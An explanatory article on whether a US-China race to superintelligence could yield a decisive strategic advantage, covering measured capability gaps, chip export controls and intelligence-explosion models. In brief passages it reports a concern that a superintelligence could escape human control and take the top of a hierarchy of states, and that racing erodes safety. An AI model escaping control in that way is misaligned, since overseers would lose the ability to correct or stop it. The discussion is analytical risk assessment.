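# How a US-China race to superintelligence could end in a decisive lead for one side

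## What would it mean to win a race to superintelligence?

Since about 2024, a growing number of American writers, executives and officials have described artificial intelligence (AI) development in the United States and China as a race. The strongest version of the claim is that whichever country first builds superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could gain a military and industrial lead that the other could not overcome. Superintelligence does not exist, so nobody can test this claim directly. People on both sides of the debate rely on measured trends in present-day AI, economic models, wargames, and comparisons with earlier weapons, especially the atomic bomb.

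### AGI, superintelligence and compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) use a slightly higher standard, the most competent humans. They place artificial superintelligence (ASI) well beyond that, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. Writers on the race often move from discussing AGI to discussing ASI because they expect AGI to lead quickly to ASI, but that forecast is contested. The timing of AGI is also uncertain. Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose estimates gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and add that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

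Compute is the computing power, mainly from advanced chips, available to train and run AI systems. A country in the race needs compute to build a capable system, and then needs more to run many copies of it.

In recent US government documents, "Super Intelligence" can mean any AI, but the literature on the race still uses the word in its older and much narrower sense. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning that federal law already gave to AI. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that meaning covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that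 humans define, which would seem to include spam filters. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What’s In A Name?* (2026), advised that the order changes no statute and binds no private party. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact. On the same day, the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which despite its name is a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for the most advanced AI models that companies build.

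### How the idea spread

The central concept is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, a writer on the race at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the book's definition: "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". The advantage is relative to other actors, so the same AI system might give it to a country two years ahead but not to one two months ahead. The definition requires only the capacity to dominate, so a state could hold the advantage without ever using it.

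For most of the following decade, talk of an AI race was vaguer than this. Mateusz notes that the House Armed Services Committee recommended winning "the AI race" in 2020, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned the Senate in 2023 that regulation might let China or somebody else move faster. Both remarks could have referred to ordinary commercial rivalry.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series arguing that countries with superintelligence would completely dominate countries without it, even those with nuclear weapons. He thought the United States could lose the race, because China could build power stations faster and could steal the algorithms, or the finished systems, from poorly guarded American laboratories. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more measured in his essay *Machines of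 Loving Grace*, published the same year. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain "robust military superiority" through AI and to share the economic benefits with countries that supported it.

The idea reached official advice in the same year, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended in its 2024 annual report that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the report cited no evidence for its claims about what the Chinese government intended to do with AGI. Mateusz adds that a declared American crash programme might provoke the Chinese programme it was meant to answer. The recommendation is to acquire AGI rather than superintelligence, and it does not address how possessing either would give the United States power over China.

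Published in March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) draws a different conclusion from the same premise. The paper, by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and an AI entrepreneur, accepts that a state which alone had superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals much as the Spanish conquerors overwhelmed the Aztecs. It argues that rivals would therefore not wait for this to happen, and that states would threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance, a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Alexandr Wang, the entrepreneur, had said in 2023 that the United States must "move fastest on the technology". The paper is partly consistent with that view, since it still wants states to compete in chips and in military uses of AI, but it treats an outright bid for monopoly as self-defeating.

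### What the winner would have

Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump from a September 2026 newspaper report: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan leaves open what the winner gets, and there are at least three possibilities.

The weakest sense of winning is arriving first, meaning that one country has a superintelligent system before the other does. This does not by itself make that country dominant. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, but the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on eastern Europe in those years.

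Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dominance over a rival. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries even though their nuclear deterrents still worked. Their examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance itself and leave rivals subject to the winner's will. The difference is large for the United States and China, because under subnuclear dominance the loser could still threaten nuclear retaliation if its survival were at stake, which would limit what the winner could demand.

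Winning could also mean dominating the world permanently, which goes slightly beyond even Bostrom's definition, as his doesn't mention duration. Mateusz thinks advocates of racing usually have in mind a victory after which the United States could impose American values on other countries at an acceptable moral cost and make them last. He doubts that a large technological gap is enough to achieve this. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but it could not secure the political outcomes it fought for.

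Both sides of the argument use Iraq as an example. *Situational Awareness* cites the rout of the Iraqi army in 1991 to show what a lead of twenty or thirty years in military technology can do. Both readings can be right, because defeating an army is a different task from governing a hostile country afterwards. Superintelligence might make the second task easier too. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that AI-driven surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable, and an occupying power could presumably use the same tools. But that is a separate claim, which a victory over China's armed forces would not establish.

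None of these outcomes guarantees that the winner will be better off than if nobody had raced. Mateusz points out that an arms race can give one side more relative power and still leave both worse off in absolute terms. He separates four propositions that advocates tend to treat as one: that an AI capable of conferring a decisive advantage is possible, that it would be good if the United States had it, that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying to build it is still the best policy once other countries react. He says most of the public debate addresses only the last and treats the rest as background.

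### The argument as a chain

Few advocates explain how a lead in AI research would give one state power over another. The full argument, pieced together from their writings, has six steps.

1. A lead in AI widens. The leader's AI takes over the research that improves AI, progress accelerates sharply (an "intelligence explosion"), and a follower that was months behind falls further back.
2. The wider lead becomes industrial output, as AI and robots build factories that make more robots.
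3. Research and output become weapons, of kinds or in numbers that the follower cannot match.
4. Those weapons defeat a nuclear-armed state, or coerce it, without ruinous retaliation.
5. The rival fails to stop the process in time.
6. The winner keeps control of its own AI.

The rival has to keep failing and the developers have to stay in control throughout the process, so the numbering is not strictly chronological.

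Critics dispute different steps in the argument. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that AI could produce weapons of this kind but expect rivals to intervene before it does. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from neutralising a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues worry most about losing control of a superintelligence. They write that a state that used superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage could put itself at the top of a hierarchy of states, but that a superintelligence that escaped human control might take that place instead.

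How much of the chain has to hold depends on the kind of victory. Reaching superintelligence first requires very little of it. A strategic monopoly over one rival requires all six steps, or some shortcut past them, while a country could achieve subnuclear dominance without defeating the nuclear deterrent. Dominating the world permanently requires more than the whole chain, because the winner would also have to prevail over every other nuclear power, and then over any country that reached superintelligence later.

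A chain of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the six has an 80% chance of holding. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26,

or about 26%. Someone who found every single step probable should still, on these numbers, bet against the conclusion.

However, the steps are not independent, because the speed of an intelligence explosion affects most of them. If it is rapid, *Situational Awareness* suggests, a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, and the rival would have less time to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that each step has a 95% chance of holding if progress is fast and a 65% chance if it is slow. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all six hold rises to about 41%, and roughly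 nine-tenths of that comes from the fast scenario.

*The Manhattan Trap*, a report by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions behind the race also make it dangerous. If superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this, then the state that is behind has a reason to strike early and both have a reason to cut corners on safety. The more convincing the prospect of that advantage, the less likely the rival is to stand by and the less likely developers are to take enough care to keep control of the system.

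The relevant probability for each step is therefore how likely it is once the earlier ones have happened. If that probability is 80% for each of the six steps, the chance of all six is 26%, whether or not the steps influence one another. This figure might understate the overall chance of a decisive lead, because this chain of steps is not the only route to one. Aschenbrenner raises the possibility that the first superintelligent systems could shut down a rival's military by hacking alone, before any robot factories exist, which would let the leader skip the industrial step. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and the percentages above only show how they combine.

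### A race without a finish line

Some sceptics reject the idea of a race itself, before considering any particular step in the argument. In *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen, who directs the international security programme at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, asks whether the metaphor fits. A race suggests a winner, a loser and perhaps a decisive edge for the winner. It also suggests a finish line, without which there is no moment at which either side has won.

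He relies on Dan Wang, the author of *Breakneck*, a book about China and the United States, who wrote in his annual letter for 2025 that there is "no race with a clear end point". Wang is sceptical only of the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, not of AI in general. He writes that Chinese laboratories are behind American ones, but not by years, so they would probably build a superintelligence soon after the Americans did. Unless the advantage were decisive immediately, Wang does not find it obvious that the United States could keep a monopoly on the technology, since it could not keep one on the bomb. He would rather see both countries try to "win the AI future", which he takes to include power supply, manufacturing and getting companies and workers to use AI.

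This is a good objection to anyone who treats reaching superintelligence as victory. It is weaker against the six-step argument, which requires only a period in which the leader can act and the follower cannot respond. Dan Wang allows for such a period when he makes an exception for an immediately decisive advantage. He and Aschenbrenner disagree about how long it would last and how much a government could do in that time.

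Roggeveen concludes that whether AI development counts as a race depends on whether AI will eclipse nuclear weapons in importance and whether the United States and China are already in an existential struggle. He writes that it mattered enormously who got the bomb first in the Second World War, but that it is less clear whether coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. Whether the two countries are already in such a struggle probably matters less than he allows, because an AI that could disarm a nuclear power would give its owner the upper hand in a cold war too.

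## How far apart are the United States and China, and are both racing?

Dan Wang judges that Chinese laboratories are behind American ones, but not by years, and every measurement from 2026 is consistent with this. However, depending on the test, the best Chinese model that year was almost level with the best American one, four months behind, or eight months behind, and the gap was either closing or growing. The argument for a decisive lead assumes a real lead that can widen, so the reasons the measurements differ matter more than any single figure.

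### The gap between the best models

The smallest estimate of the gap comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Its editors concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). According to Rogelberg (2026), the finding rests on scores from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

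A percentage is a poor way to express this gap, because Arena turns votes into chess-style ratings, in which only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. The top models are rated near 1,500, so a gap of 2.7% is roughly 40 points, which means that voters prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Both models can answer many of the questions people ask on such a site, so the votes are weak evidence of which model is better at hard tasks.

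The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The United States led on this index throughout 2023 to 2025, and Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. A newer Epoch AI figure, for January to May 2026, shows a four-month lag for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This lag differs from China's because OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models, while Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed. The two lags were probably close that spring, since the open-weight Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored slightly higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max.

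Estimates in months are also sensitive to small differences in score. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. GLM-5.1, from the Beijing company Zhipu (Z.ai), came out the same month and scored 149.9, just below what OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier. The two Chinese models differ by less than two points, which is within Epoch's margin of error of several points, but that difference adds three months to the lag.

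The US government's own tests showed a longer lag. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then, and found it level with GPT-5, about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the lag was about two months. CAISI had committed to its nine benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public, so the model was unlikely to have seen the questions from those two in training.

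CAISI's method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

Fitting this formula to all the results gives each model a single capability score, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about twelve, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

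That is a much larger gap than 2.7%, and CAISI's individual results help to explain why. In three mathematics contests, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored at least 96% and were within three percentage points of each other. A test cannot show how much better one model is when both get nearly everything right. In cybersecurity challenges GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 32%, and on a non-public test of translating software between programming languages they scored 78% and 44%. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each benchmark suits the models of a particular era, so following one fixed set of tests over the years will misjudge the gap.

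Developers can also prepare for public tests. Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be teaching to the test without meaning to. His result is especially useful because CAISI has a political mandate. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and the state of international competition, according to NIST, its parent agency. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI may have an agenda, noting that its chart shows the gap widening while the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a private research firm, shows it roughly constant. Tveit Ihle independently reached a similar number, so bias probably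 doesn't explain CAISI's eight-month estimate, though whether the gap is widening is less certain.

Cybersecurity is the tested skill closest to military use. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate is based on 70 tests of narrow skills, and Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 465* that the lag is somewhat longer when a model has to attack a simulated network over many steps. Later that month, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's new Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. It completed 17 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. On a separate set of 41 browser vulnerabilities,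 the American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. The simulated network had no active defenders, so even the American result is far from proof that a model could penetrate a military system.

In the autumn, measures of the gap moved in opposite directions. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap on LiveBench, another collection of tests, at 3% in October, down from 9% in May. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model. A few days later, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a record low of about 3%, but this appears to be the same calculation.

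By late November, however, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on Artificial Analysis's index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports these scores and suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, from three to six. Part of the drop came from a change in the index's method. The article also cites Epoch for a general gap of six to seven months, but the original source, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only cyber skills. Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie's June forecast, reported in Shen's (2026) *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*, is harder to judge because it concerned Anthropic's model at the time, and the frontier has since moved.

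The difficult and private tests matter more than the others for judging a decisive lead, because automating AI research or breaking into defended networks is difficult work that no developer can rehearse. China was probably six to ten months behind on those tests in 2026. All these figures compare models that outsiders could test, and laboratories in either country may have better ones in house.

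### Chips and export controls

The United States has its clearest advantage in compute. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, it had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined power of the chips that train and run AI) in May 2025, and China had 15%. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion operations per second at low precision, according to Tom's Hardware, while Nvidia's Rubin performs 50 quadrillion when running a model and has twice the memory. China would need about 25 of the Huawei chips to match one Rubin on raw speed, plus the networking and software to make them work together.

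The United States has tried to preserve this advantage since October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department to ship chips above set performance limits, including many that foreign factories make with American technology. The department also keeps an "entity list" of organisations that American firms cannot freely supply. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026).

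President Trump has partly relaxed the controls by allowing Nvidia to sell China the H200, an older chip than Rubin, in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. In *Sharper* (2026), a collection from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Janet Egan and James Sanders argue that these sales threaten a key American advantage. Egan and Michelle Nie want tighter restrictions on chipmaking equipment, because an equipment ban would limit the chips China can make for years, while a chip ban limits what it can buy now. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, supports the chip sales because he would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to build its own.

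Chinese companies can also get compute without importing chips, by renting time in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware calls this an open secret. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals after a scandal involving Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed. By November 2026, data centres in the region reportedly had idle capacity while Zhipu had postponed releases for lack of chips. If those reports are right, the controls were still limiting Chinese companies' access to compute, and H200 sales had not made up the shortage. Other companies smuggle chips into China, though the trade is secret and its size can only be estimated. Because of rentals and smuggling, China's 15% share understates the compute its companies can use.

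Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, by contrast, thinks Chinese progress on limited hardware casts doubt on how long American supremacy can last. Despite the controls, China has followed closely, some months behind, and American companies allege that it did so partly by training on the outputs of American models. But no Chinese laboratory has yet taken the lead on Epoch's index.

### Does China have a hidden advantage?

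The United States also leads in funding. The 2026 AI Index puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, as Caixin Global (2026) reported, up from about $109 billion in 2024. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Comparisons of private investment exaggerate the difference because they leave out state money and what large companies such as Alibaba spend from their own revenue. China is also producing more notable models with the resources it has. In 2024 Segal counted forty from the United States and fifteen from China, and the 2026 index lists fifty American models and thirty Chinese ones.

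Many people in Washington nevertheless believe that China has some other strength that will soon make a difference. In a December 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, examines six such beliefs, three about inputs (talent, electricity and data) and three about use (commercialisation, the popularity of open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy). She argues that people who hold them mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for capabilities, and that Americans are unwilling to accept limits on the speed of AI development more because of fear of China than because of any benchmark result.

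The case for China on talent is that it trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, by Segal's figure, and that some prominent ones have returned from America. Qian replies that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much and cannot offer as much compute for experiments. Qian's count is good evidence against a general exodus, but it covers only people who had already emigrated by 2019, so it doesn't show how many younger researchers now choose to stay in China. Some of her other figures can be read as less favorable to the United States. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, so a small Chinese team can evidently stay within months of the frontier. People of Chinese origin also make up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States,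 so the American lead depends partly on immigration policy.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian points out that it has less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Neither point weakens China's advantage much, because total supply matters more to data centres than supply per person, and a government that wanted AI badly enough could move power from factories to computers. Her better argument is that chips are scarcer than power. Cheap electricity lets China run less efficient chips, but it cannot replace the chips China lacks. This argument holds only while the chip shortage lasts. If Huawei's output grew quickly or Washington let many more Nvidia chips through, China could probably connect the new chips to the grid faster than American companies could, as Aschenbrenner feared in *Situational Awareness*. But Qian is asking about a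 short American slowdown, and over a few months China's extra power probably wouldn't matter.

Qian's case on data is strong for the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Laboratories in both countries draw mostly on the same public internet, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. The companies behind large Chinese platforms have little reason to share their data with rivals, though Tencent, which owns WeChat, could presumably use its own. Qian adds that the first stage now matters less. She cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that its share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while the share for later training on specialised tasks would rise from 5% to 55%. Surveillance footage and chat logs help little with those tasks, and China's industry for producing specialised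 training data is young.

Beliefs about the use of AI lead to a different worry, that America is ahead only at the frontier and China is ahead in everything else, so America would lose its one advantage by slowing down. The figures support this only in part. China is struggling commercially. Lea counts more than 1,100 Chinese language models in a price war and thinks the industry may make no profit until 2030. But China does lead in open-weight models, and Cloutier and colleagues judge that the best of them can do much of the coding work behind Anthropic's revenue. American companies could lose customers and influence as a result, but that alone would not bring China closer to superintelligence.

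Qian also overstates the gap when she writes that Epoch's index has China "nowhere close to catching up". The index shows China consistently behind, but by an average of seven months, and by only four at the closest.

### Is Washington racing to superintelligence?

American officials speak of a race. In June, Hass (2026) played clips of two of them on *The Beijing Brief*, a Brookings Institution podcast. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was second and "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI.

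US officials' goal in the race is less clear. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, several Biden officials believed that AGI was close and would bring lasting dominance to whoever had it first, and they used chip controls to keep China from reaching it. Trump's advisers are divided. Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Sacks defines victory as a world that runs on American technology. That goal has more to do with market share than with superintelligence, and it also explains his support for chip exports.

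On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The choice of an intelligence chief suggests the White House sees AI partly as a security matter. A few days earlier, the president had ordered agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the name isn't evidence of a project to build superintelligence.

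Companies run the American effort to build superintelligence. Segal compares the federal government's $3.3 billion for non-defence AI research in 2025 with the $109 billion of private investment the year before. The companies also have reasons to exaggerate the race. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in 2017 while arguing for billions in public money for OpenAI. One of the officials later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. When Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding leaderboard in July 2026, Sacks used the race to argue against excessive regulation, saying that the United States could not risk slowing down, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported.

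### Is Beijing?

China's government has wanted to lead the world in AI since at least 2017, when the State Council set that goal for 2030. Its published plans are mostly about using AI. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's fullest national strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on using AI across industries to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, has a single cautious phrase about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". In the *People's Daily*, the state planning commission compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more naturally as "general-purpose" AI, which suggests wide use more than a superhuman mind.

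The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu have said that they are pursuing AGI, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, presented a roadmap in September 2025 that treats AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence. These companies spend a fraction of what their American rivals do. Prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that the American approach of training ever larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both believe real AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world.

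Some analysts doubt that Beijing's aims are so modest. Segal writes that the Communist Party firmly controls the technology companies and has spent a decade speeding the flow of AI to the armed forces. Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum of CNAS describe AI as central to how the party sees its contest with the United States. These claims don't contradict the published strategy, because they could all be true of a government that considers AI very useful but has no plan for superintelligence. The published strategy doesn't rule out a secret programme, however.

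The better evidence of whether China is racing is what its government has done with chips. A state project to build AGI would probably have to take scarce compute from many companies and concentrate it in one place. Transformer found no concerted move to do this, and such a move would be hard to hide from the companies that lost their chips. But Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, attributes China's emphasis on using AI partly to its shortage of chips and capital, which makes relying on scale unattractive. If she is right, Beijing's restraint depends on its circumstances as well as its beliefs, and a larger supply of chips or convincing signs that an American company was close to superintelligence could change its policy.

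## Would a lead of a few months widen or close?

On difficult and private tests, Chinese models were probably six to ten months behind American ones in 2026. At the present pace of research, a lead of that size is unlikely to settle a contest between two great powers. It would matter much more if AI took over the research and sped it up, and if the follower had trouble copying or stealing what the leader learned.

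### The feedback loop

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

Most recent models of the process focus on software, which AI can improve without waiting for new chips. A better algorithm raises software efficiency, meaning that a developer gets the same capability from less compute. The developer can then run more AI researchers on the chips it already owns, and they find further improvements that let it run still more.

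This loop can also slow down, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* that progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the last, even though it adds twice as much.

Whether that happens depends on the returns to research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, define these returns by how much software efficiency increases when the number of researchers doubles. The returns are 1 if efficiency also doubles and 2 if it quadruples. Progress accelerates when the returns are above 1.

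A simple case shows why. Suppose that AI does all the research, that the stock of chips is fixed, and that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much work. If r is the returns to research, each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 2 and a first doubling that takes twelve months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. With r = 1 every doubling takes twelve months. With r = 0.5 they take 12, 24 and 48 months, and the explosion fizzles out.

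A constant lead in months becomes more valuable when progress accelerates like this. If a follower is six months behind the leader on the r = 2 path, the leader's software starts out about 1.3 times as efficient as the follower's. After seven doublings, roughly three years later, it is seven times as efficient as the follower's.

Taken literally, the same formula fits infinitely many doublings into 41 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this would really happen, and he shows that the infinity depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice an AI system has to train or modify its successor before the successor can contribute anything. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If Tₙ is the length of the nth trip round the loop, capability can go to infinity by some date only if

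T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …

adds up to a finite number, while the gains from all the trips add up without limit. Trips of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year meet the first requirement. If no trip can ever take less than a week, the requirement fails, however large the improvement from each one.

Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is likely. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines might take decades, improving the first stage of a model's training takes months, and rewriting the software tools around a finished model can take seconds. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes a model good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements early. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI replaced human researchers, settle at a steady and much faster rate, then level off.

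The software loop may not be the only one. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, describes two wider loops. In the first, AI also improves chip design, and in the second it improves chip production as well. These loops are slower, but they could continue after software improvements have run out.

### Chips, experiments and other limits

An AI researcher with an idea still has to test it, which usually means training a model. Companies already use most of their research compute for such experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold and the number of chips did not, most of the researchers might be waiting for chips. Thinking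 more about each experiment could make up for some of the shortage, but nobody knows how much. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from how companies responded to changes in relative prices, but their results were inconclusive.

Compute may limit progress in a second way. Hans Gundlach and co-authors found that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year in the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold a year in small ones, which means that many better algorithms help only with a lot of compute. In the extreme case, a company whose compute stopped growing would eventually gain nothing from further discoveries. However, companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. A company short of chips would look for ones that suit small runs, and might find them.

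Some parts of the work may also be hard to automate. If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve without limit and half from one that it cannot improve at all, driving the first cost to zero would only double overall efficiency. Individual improvements can also be limited. If the code that runs a model on its chips already achieves 50% of what the hardware allows, perfecting that code can gain at most a factor of two. For reasons like these, Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on whatever AI is still bad at.

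A shortage of compute would make an intelligence explosion slower and smaller in both countries, but less so in the United States, which has several times as many advanced chips as China. This advantage would matter much less if the scarce input were human judgement about which problems to work on.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to measure the loop. They say progress becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it accelerates without any growth in human labour or compute, if

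(returns to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (better AI from more efficient software) > 1.

One estimate puts the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about seven points. For the feedback loop between AI and AI research to sustain itself, a seven-point gain would have to roughly triple research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

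The best available figure is lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the authors conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", although it seems to be getting stronger. By my arithmetic, reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

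That conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. The threshold of 15% assumes that software efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of tenfold a year. With that figure alone changed, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would exceed it. Other corrections weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Research as a whole also gains less than the productivity of the people doing it, because people are only one input. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing that much faster, the returns to it may be lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. The loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself, but the shortfall is smaller than the uncertainty in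 these estimates.

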